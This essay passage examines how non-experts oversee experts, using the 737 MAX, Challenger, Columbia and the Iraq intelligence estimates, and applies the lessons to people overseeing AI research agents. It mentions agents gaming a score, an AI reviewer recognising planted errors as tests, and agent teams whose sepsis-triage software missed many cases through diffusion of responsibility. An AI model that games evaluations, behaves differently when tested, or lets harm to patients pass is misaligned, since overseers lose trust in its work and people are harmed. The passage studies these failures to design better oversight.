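Some members of the panel had an interest in its conclusions. They included the president, the chairman, a trustee and a senior vice president of the Aerospace Corporation, and the panel recommended making full use of organisations like Aerospace. The panel's chairman had retired from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor for SBIRS High, and the panel found no systemic fault in how industry carried out the programs.

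The loss of expertise was only one cause of the overruns. *Acquisition of Space Systems* (Kim, Axelband and colleagues, 2015) also attributes them to immature technology, changing requirements and over-optimism about commercial standards. The cost of another program, the AEHF communications satellites, rose by $1.08 billion between May 2000 and November 2001, and two-thirds of the increase paid for things the military had added to its order. A contractor can hardly be blamed for those additions, but good government engineers could have worked out what each would cost before anyone approved it.

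By 2005 the Pentagon was moving back towards stronger oversight. Yet the Space Force's main programs are still 32%, or $11.4 billion, over their original budgets, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Cites $11 Billion Cost Overruns and Launch Delivery Bottlenecks* (2026). This is probably partly because expertise takes decades to rebuild and partly because it was never enough to keep such programs on budget. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Ainsworth, a space acquisition official, describes efforts to keep program managers in their posts longer and to let engineers reach senior rank through technical skill, which the 2003 panel had also wanted.

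### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design and has never employed enough engineers to do all the work. It therefore lets some employees of the manufacturer act on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 such employees. Boeing chose and paid them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the aircraft, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

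The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful. It could now move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and it could activate at lower speeds and on the reading of a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not know this. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

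People at Boeing had the expertise to see the danger. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA received documents mentioning this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. In a later settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

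Ending delegation might not have prevented the crashes, because a government engineer who read the same outdated description of MCAS could also have approved it. The FAA needed its own access to the test results and enough staff to notice that a modest feature had become dangerous. It also had to decide which items were routine enough to delegate, and that is hard when it relies on the manufacturer to say what is new.

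A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve companies' representatives individually and bars the companies from interfering with their work. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. This will let the agency see whether its inspectors keep finding defects that Boeing's staff do not.

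### Staff for a buyer of AI research

A government or foundation that paid for work by AI researchers could hire its own program directors, probably people who had done similar research. In Anthropic's experiment on training strong models with weak ones, Anthropic's researchers did much of this job, including setting the goal and noticing when the agents had gamed the score. But they worked for the company that made the agents, and an outside buyer would have to recruit from the same small pool.

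A director who supervises AI agents would have some advantages over one who supervises chemists. A complete record of an AI agent's commands can be kept, and the director can run the same agent again with one detail changed, whereas a chemist's day in the laboratory cannot be replayed. Records and repeat runs are better than site visits, provided the contract gives the buyer access to the records and enough computing power to use them.

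Staying competent would be harder. The nine agents in Anthropic's experiment did 800 hours of work in five days. At that rate, they would do about seven years of one person's full-time work between two quarterly reviews. A director appointed for three years might know the field well on arrival and be out of date within months. Future directors might also be harder to find. People learn to ask whether a figure is for the cell or the pack by building batteries, and if AI systems do nearly all the experiments, fewer people will get that practice. A buyer could pay its staff to do some research themselves, even though an AI system would do it faster, and treat the cost as training.

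The buyer could also use AI systems as its technical staff. If the same company supplies both the AI researcher and the AI reviewer, the buyer is in much the same position as the FAA. An AI reviewer does not fear for its job, so the pressure that Boeing's representatives reported may not arise. But the supplier decides how to train the reviewer and when to replace it, and has a commercial interest in a reviewer that approves its products. Buying the reviewer from a competitor removes that interest, though the competitor may have its own reasons to find fault.

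The buyer can test a reviewer, whoever supplies it, by planting errors in finished work and counting how many it reports. If it finds 18 out of 20, the best estimate of its success rate is 90%, but the true rate for errors of that kind could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The buyer also learns little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and a capable reviewer may recognise a clumsily planted error as a test. To make the test realistic, the buyer needs people who know how this sort of research goes wrong.

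## How executives find out what their engineers know

A chief executive with thousands of engineers may still not learn what they know, because most news reaches the top through several layers of managers. Suppose serious warnings must pass through four managers, each of whom passes on 80% of those they receive. Only about 41% would reach the chief executive, even though no one lied and each manager passed on most of the warnings.

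Silence is therefore weak evidence that all is well. If one project in ten has a serious problem and an engineer always reports it, about 6% of the projects the executive hears nothing about still have a serious problem. Removing a layer of managers raises the share of warnings that reach the executive to 51%, but leaves the remaining managers with more people to supervise. A second route with only two managers would deliver 64% of warnings on its own. Together with the original route, it would deliver 79% if the two failed independently, but they may not, because managers who share a belief tend to drop the same warnings.

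### A general among physicists

Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge of the American atomic bomb project in September 1942. That October he asked physicists in Chicago how accurately they had estimated the amount of material needed for one bomb. They told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves compares himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. He could not check the physics, but he understood how hard that uncertainty made it to plan a factory.

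Nobody knew which way of making the material would work, so the scientists in charge before Groves had recommended trying several at once. Groves funded three on an industrial scale. One plant forced uranium gas through porous barriers, another separated uranium with magnets, and reactors in Washington State made plutonium. This meant Groves didn't have to decide which group of physicists was right.

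Groves also sent outsiders to inspect the work. In November 1942 a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, visited the laboratories and compared the methods. In April 1944 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer suggested using a Navy process that separated uranium by heat, which Groves had seen and passed over in 1942. Groves sent Lewis and two others to inspect it, and within weeks of their favourable report he ordered a plant built within 90 days. The plant's slightly enriched uranium then fed the other two uranium plants.

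Groves chose the sites and contractors, set deadlines and fought for scarce materials. He picked Oppenheimer to run the Los Alamos laboratory, although Oppenheimer had never managed anything large and security officers objected. But he left the design of the bomb to Oppenheimer. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium would not work in the simplest design, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a harder one. Groves relied on two scientific advisers, James Conant and Richard Tolman, to help him judge technical decisions like this one.

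Groves's secrecy rules also kept information from people who needed it. Managers at the uranium plants did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal, and they stored it dangerously until a physicist from Los Alamos noticed on a visit. Few executives could copy Groves's methods in full, because few can afford to build every option. He also had a goal that anyone could verify, and the test explosion of July 1945 showed that the plutonium design worked.

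### The night before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle program had four levels. Contractors were at Level IV, project managers at NASA's centres at Level III, the program manager at Level II, and a senior headquarters official at Level I. Before every launch, each level certified to the one above that its part was ready.

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, which were built in segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The flight with the coldest O-rings until then, at 53°F, had also leaked the most hot gas past the first ring. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with cold O-rings to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

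In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, objected. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, and nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

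Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to show that a launch was safe, but that night it was trying to prove that the launch was unsafe. It could not, partly because joints had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The discussion had compared only flights with damage, and including the undamaged flights would have provided stronger evidence. Three of about 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damaged O-rings, compared with all four colder flights. An executive could have asked about the undamaged flights without knowing anything about rubber.

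Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke by phone to Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, about the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, which he later testified were a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. At five the next morning, he and his manager told Marshall's director that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed. They were describing what had been a recommendation not to launch. The director was outside the launch chain and told neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official at Level I. Aldrich and Moore also did not know that the O-ring problem had formally barred launches since the previous summer, or that Mulloy had waived that restriction for six flights in a row. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

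The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is plausible, though the conclusion rests partly on what officials said after the accident, when they had strong reasons to say it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation, summarised in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). People gradually redefine an anomaly as normal, which Vaughan calls "the normalization of deviance". If Marshall's managers no longer considered O-ring damage alarming, an order to report all alarming news would not have helped. Aldrich's testimony partly supports Vaughan's explanation. The booster project had not classed the damage as an anomaly, so the damage never entered the log that Level II reviewed.

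The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that engineers and managers also disagreed about the overall danger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at about 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other. For a failure of the main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent engineer 1 or 2 in 100.

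The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not settle the argument, because a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per flight has a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely. The damaged O-rings were more informative. Hot gas had eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

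### Columbia and the missing photographs

The second loss was Columbia, which launched on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They estimated it with a model called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted that the foam would go all the way through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated the damage from small debris.

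NASA engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three requests, which went through three different managers, two of whom contacted the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the team analysing the impact. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

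The engineers wanted the photographs to find out how bad the damage was, but learned that they would first have to show a "mandatory need" for them, which meant showing that the damage might be serious. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who led the team with a contractor's manager, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

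At seven in the morning on 24 January, the engineers presented their analysis to a packed room and stressed its uncertainties. An hour later, a manager summarised it aloud for Ham's team, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but concluded that there was no threat to the flight. Nobody asked a technical question, and the minutes omitted the subject. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

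The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had asked who wanted the photographs instead of whether they would be useful. The management team met five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings. It relied on a tile expert who was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's edge, where the foam had struck. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military pictures could be. Some engineers had kept quiet because they feared ridicule. Ham had said nothing could be done about any damage, but the board judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

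Filtering explains only part of this, because the engineers themselves had concluded that the flight was safe. When a manager asked several of them on 27 January whether they agreed, they all did, although most still wanted the pictures. An executive who asked them only whether Columbia was safe would have heard yes. The pictures would have come up if the executive had also asked what they had requested and not received.

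### An office that can say no

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but the safety offices at its field centres still got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found it unchanged in 2003. The safety offices also had no power to halt a mission. During Columbia's flight, NASA's top safety official, Bryan O'Connor, heard about the possible request for photographs and deferred to the shuttle managers.

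The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. The authority would set technical requirements, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under such rules, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring restriction himself. A program manager could not punish unwelcome findings by cutting the authority's budget. Because the authority could refuse approval, people who wanted to launch would again have to prove that it was safe.

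The most encouraging precedent is SUBSAFE, a strict safety certification program with its own technical authority, which the US Navy introduced for its submarines in 1963. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified. Submarines and their crews' training also changed in many other ways over the same period, so the program cannot account for all of the improvement.

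NASA adopted a version of the board's proposal. Before a launch in July 2006, its chief engineer and O'Connor, who was still in charge of safety, both withheld their approval because more foam might come loose. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely. Griffin made the decision knowing that they objected and why. The memory of Columbia may have changed O'Connor's behaviour as much as the new rules did.

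All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. If the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights. NASA had also made other changes, redesigning parts of the fuel tank and inspecting the shuttle in orbit. A technical authority may refuse too often, because people will blame it more readily for an accident than for a delay. It also depends on engineers to tell it about problems.

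### Bosses who know the work

An executive who understands the work may need less help interpreting it. *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (Goodall, 2011) looked at the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. Hospitals run by physicians had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by other managers.

Goodall acknowledged that this does not prove that physicians lead better. The study compared hospitals at one point in time, and an excellent hospital may find it easier to attract a distinguished doctor as its head. The scores depended partly on a survey of specialists, who may think well of hospitals run by their peers. The sample also left out ordinary hospitals. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2019), Janke, Propper and Sadun followed English public hospitals as their chief executives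 changed and found little evidence that individual chief executives affected performance. If the same is true of American hospitals, the leaders probably did not cause the difference Goodall found.

Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, used surveys of nearly 35,000 workers in the United States and Britain, which included questions such as whether the boss could do the worker's job. The boss's competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they measured. In data that followed the same people over time, workers who stayed in the same job became more satisfied when they rated their supervisor as more competent. This rules out the explanation that cheerful people give high ratings to everything. But workers who start to enjoy the job for some other reason may also start to think better of the boss, and satisfied workers don't necessarily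 do better work.

Neither study measured whether bad news reached the boss. Challenger is a reason for doubt. Lund ran Thiokol's engineering and Hardy was Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, so both could follow the argument about the O-rings. Hardy's knowledge may even have made him readier to reject it.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

The public learned about the Challenger teleconference because some of the engineers who had disagreed with their managers took risks to talk about it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission about the call, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol took away his responsibilities and restored them only after members of Congress protested.

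AI agents have no careers to protect, but a team of them running on one model may lack a dissenter like Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued against launching Challenger. Developers also train agents to stick to their instructions, which can stop an agent from raising a problem outside its own task.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 business tasks. The teams did better on business goals but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

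In one study, AI agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams where a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

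Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model checked the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete software, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. The table shows the average gain of several arrangements over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after adjusting for those three behaviours.

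| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. This worked well on average, but less well for two of the models. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable arrangement. The specification did not lead to more testing, so it seems to have worked differently, by making every agent more cautious.

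Several more obvious remedies failed to close the gap. In one, the agents reviewed each other's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. In another, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In a third, programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, much as NASA's engineers were supposed to. A duty to report doesn't help when nobody has looked for the problem, whereas the safety lead had both a reason to look and the power to act.

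The experiment gives good evidence that naming a lead changed the results, because the researchers decided which teams had one. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. The AI model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other. In most cases, the lead and the specification together brought teams close to the single agent on the second task too. All the agents were Claude models, and teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

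A buyer can plant errors to test an AI reviewer, and the same method can measure filtering inside an AI team. If a warning reaches the executive in only 41 of 100 runs, the agents' records should show whether, in each of the other 59, no agent ran the test, an agent saw the defect and left it to another, or the manager agent dropped it from the summary.

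## Policymakers and intelligence assessments they cannot verify

In intelligence work, warnings sometimes get lost on their way up the organisation, and weak claims come to look stronger. A president who reads that a foreign government "probably" has a hidden weapons plant is at the end of a long chain of people. A source spoke to an intelligence officer, who may have worked for another country's service, and the officer wrote a report that disguised the source's identity. An analyst combined it with other reports and chose a probability word, analysts from other agencies argued over the wording, and an editor cut the result to a page. The president sees a judgement, a probability word and perhaps a level of confidence, but usually cannot tell who the sources were or even how many there were.

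### Probability and confidence

American intelligence analysts work under rules that give each probability word a fixed range, which is meant to make their judgements easier to interpret. The rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

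| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Some of these ranges are wide, so a policymaker who would act at 75% but not at 60% cannot decide based on "likely" alone and has to ask for a number.

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for an estimate is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and eight heads in ten tosses would hardly change that estimate. If somebody has bent the coin in an unknown way, 50% may still be the best first estimate, but eight heads in ten tosses should raise it to about 75% (if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start). Both estimates start at 50%, but the one for the fair coin deserves much more confidence. ODNI bars analysts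 from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake one for the other.

The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and say what would change their minds. In October 2002 the agencies told policymakers that "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents" (BW stands for biological warfare). That sentence contains no probability, no confidence level and no source. A version that met the standards might have read:

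> Iraq probably has mobile facilities for producing biological agents. We have low confidence in this judgement because nearly all the detail comes from one defector. A foreign service controls him, and we have not been able to question him. We are assuming he worked where he says he did, and we would withdraw the judgement if we found evidence that he was elsewhere.

A reader who knows no biology could at least ask why nobody had questioned the defector.

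### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The original sentence comes from a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. Senators asked for it as Congress prepared to vote on war, and the agencies produced it in about three weeks. They expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

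President Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out why the prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been wrong. Its 2005 report traced the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly 100 reports based on them. The Germans would not let American intelligence officers interview him. Several CIA officers came to doubt him before the war, but their doubts did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

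Powell told the United Nations that four sources supported the claim. One was Curveball, and two others had supplied far less detail than he had. The fourth was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so analysts went on using it. Satellite pictures should also have raised doubts, because they showed a wall where Curveball said that trucks drove in and out. Analysts decided that the Iraqis had put the wall there as a deception, and once they explained contrary evidence that way, hardly anything could have changed their minds.

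Three weeks was also too little time to settle an argument about aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and the CIA and most other agencies believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought they probably were not. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department and also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme at all. The tubes matched those in a rocket Iraq already made, but army specialists who should have known this had told their colleagues that rockets were an unlikely use. A policymaker who could not settle the technical dispute could still have asked which agency knew most about centrifuges and what it thought. The answer would have been mixed, because the Energy Department believed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding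 its nuclear programme.

The estimate was about 90 pages long. The State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme appeared in the summary, but the department's doubts about reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa were in an annex near the back. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The public version, released days after the classified one, left out many of the qualifications, including some instances of "we judge".

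The president also received short daily briefings, which the commission thought were worse than the estimate. Their headlines were more alarming, and their repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

In Britain, a committee under the former civil servant Robin Butler found similar faults in 2004. Some of MI6's sources were passing on what they had heard from others. The claim that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order had reached MI6 this way, and the government published it without specifying the type of weapon. Two of the main sources that MI6 still considered reliable after the war had sent less worrying reports than the rest. The committee concluded that the government's published dossier had made the evidence seem fuller and firmer than it was.

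### One source counted three times

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret plant. A report arrives that is three times as likely to appear if the plant exists as if it does not. The report triples the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the probability to 43%. If three independent people each supply such a report, the odds become 27:4, or 87%. But if all three reports trace back to one person, the second and third add nothing and the probability is still 43%.

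The analyst who misses the reports' common origin would write "very likely" on the directive's scale where "unlikely" was correct. Policymakers who cannot judge the evidence can still ask how many people it comes from, and whether any of them had spoken to each other or read the same document. Reports that partly overlap provide more evidence than a single report but less than fully independent ones, and calculating how much requires a formula for correlated opinions.

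A team of AI researchers can create the same illusion if ten agents cite one flawed experiment. If the principal has the agents' complete records, tracing the error should be easier than it was with Curveball, because the principal doesn't have to persuade a foreign service to reveal its source. But the records may not show a mistaken assumption that all the agents learned in training.

### The bin Laden estimates

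In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but the evidence also fitted a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes the estimates President Obama's advisers gave him. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and most others were near 80%. The lowest estimate, of 30 or 40%, came from a "red team" instructed to argue against the evidence. Obama complained that the discussion had brought more confusion, and concluded that the odds were about even.

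Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker should reduce such a spread to one number. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally credible, that number is their average, 69%. The reasoning is the same as for two urns that look alike, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one, and would contradict themselves by betting at any other odds.

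When some estimates deserve more trust, the average should give them more weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the red team, because its job was to be sceptical. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. They would also ask whether the team leader had become too attached to the theory. They think analysts should do this weighting, since a president knows less about which analysts to trust. But whoever chooses the weights gains some of the real authority over the decision, so a president has reason to ask how the average would change under different weights.

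On their account, Obama's even odds gave the low estimates too much influence. People often lower a probability out of caution, but they should apply that caution when weighing the consequences instead. Suppose that catching bin Laden has a value of 100 and raiding the wrong house has a value of −60. The raid is then worthwhile at any probability above 37.5%, so a dispute over whether the probability is 60% or 95% doesn't affect the decision. If raiding the wrong house has a value of −150, the threshold rises to 60%. A president would then order the raid at the average estimate of 69%, but not after lowering it to 50%. Setting these values is the president's job and requires no expertise in intelligence.

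The president also has to decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that a statement of confidence is most useful when it describes how much new information might change the estimate. If another month of surveillance is equally likely to change a 60% estimate to 90% or to 30%, waiting may be sensible, unless the target might leave. If nothing the agencies can do will change the estimate, there is no reason to delay.

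Averaging works only if everybody has seen the same evidence, which Morell said was the case here. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example where it fails. Two analysts both start out thinking there is a 5% chance of war. One discovers arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst is missing what the other knows. If the two discoveries are independent evidence, the combined probability is about 84%.

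*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, objects to the whole approach. It denies that Obama meant 50% as an estimate, and reads him as saying that he had to decide without knowing. Obama did speak of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". But a week after the raid he also called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, according to the radio station KUNC (2014). The objection has some force when analysts invent precise numbers to look authoritative. But anyone who orders a raid is acting as though the chance of success is high enough, so refusing to name a probability does not avoid the need to judge it.

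Bin Laden was in the compound. This fits an estimate of 95% slightly better than one of 60%, but a single result is very weak evidence of who judged the intelligence best.

### How often analysts are right

Measuring accuracy takes many forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. They measured discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separated events that occurred from events that did not, and calibration, which is whether events given a 75% chance, for example, happened about 75% of the time. The analysts did very well on both. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and analysts did worse on harder questions.

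The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might give a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. Underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy, perhaps because a confident mistake there would be embarrassing. A policymaker with the scores could correct for this without knowing the subject, by treating the analysts' "75%" as nearer 90%. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the forecasts statistically removed much of the error.

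The study covers one group of analysts, whose unit already assigned numerical probabilities to its forecasts and whose director, Barnes, was a co-author. Analysts may take more care when they know someone will score them. Most importantly, the study could include only forecasts whose outcomes became clear. The Iraq estimate was mostly about what was already hidden in the country, and analysts who make such judgements may wait years for feedback or never get any. Accuracy in forecasting elections and ceasefires therefore does not guarantee accuracy in judging whether a country has secret weapons.

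A buyer of AI research could collect this kind of record quickly, because an AI researcher can forecast the result of every experiment before running it. In a week it might produce more scored forecasts than the Canadian analysts made in years. The buyer would learn how far to trust the system's probabilities about experiments, but its probability that a future model will be safe might still be badly wrong.

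### Rival teams and devil's advocates

The Iraq estimate might have been better if someone had been assigned to challenge it. In 1976 critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union, and its director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write rival assessments from the same secret evidence. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air defence. The third and best known, usually called Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes and studied Soviet aims. The organisers deliberately chose members for it who already took a darker view of those aims than the CIA did.

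Team B fairly criticized CIA analysts for tending to assume that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. But it made bad mistakes. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviets had built by then. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system. Similar reasoning was used to explain away the wall at Curveball's site. Team B's conclusions soon leaked, and opponents of arms control used them to support their case.

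The organisers had picked the team for its opinions, so its disagreement with the CIA was no evidence that the CIA was wrong. Policymakers had to judge the arguments themselves, which was the job they had wanted experts to do. The exercise could still help if the team exposed a specific assumption that an outsider could ask about.

In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range weapons, and it dismissed many signs of the coming war. Afterwards, Israel strengthened research at other agencies so that ministers would not depend on one service, and military intelligence set up a small permanent unit to argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

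A devil's advocate who objects to everything will object whether the official view is right or wrong, so the objections give no warning of error and listeners learn to ignore them. A unit that objects selectively gives more information, but its members have to stake their reputations on each objection, and colleagues may resent them for it.

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that no reorganisation can prevent all intelligence failures. Evidence before a surprise attack is usually ambiguous, leaders often ignore good warnings, and each remedy has drawbacks. An intelligence service can become more sensitive to danger only by raising more false alarms. If an attack comes in one month out of 100, and analysts warn before 90% of attacks but also in 5% of quiet months, only about 15% of their warnings are correct. Israel partly mobilised in May 1973, but no attack came, which made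 a second expensive mobilisation harder to justify that autumn.

Betts later applied the argument to Iraq. He thought it was reasonable to guess that Iraq still had weapons, given its past weapons programmes and its obstruction of inspectors, but that the analysts should have admitted how little recent evidence they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser reached a similar view from nearly 400 declassified estimates, finding that analysts often use methods meant to eliminate uncertainty when they should assess it. A policymaker who accepts Betts's argument would put less effort into finding a procedure that guarantees correct assessments and more into making plans that can withstand a wrong one.

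Some of these faults have led to new rules. A research paper from National Intelligence University lists the Iraq estimate among the estimates that used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress told the agencies in 2004 to express uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards* says the standards were last approved in June 2023.

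### Political pressure

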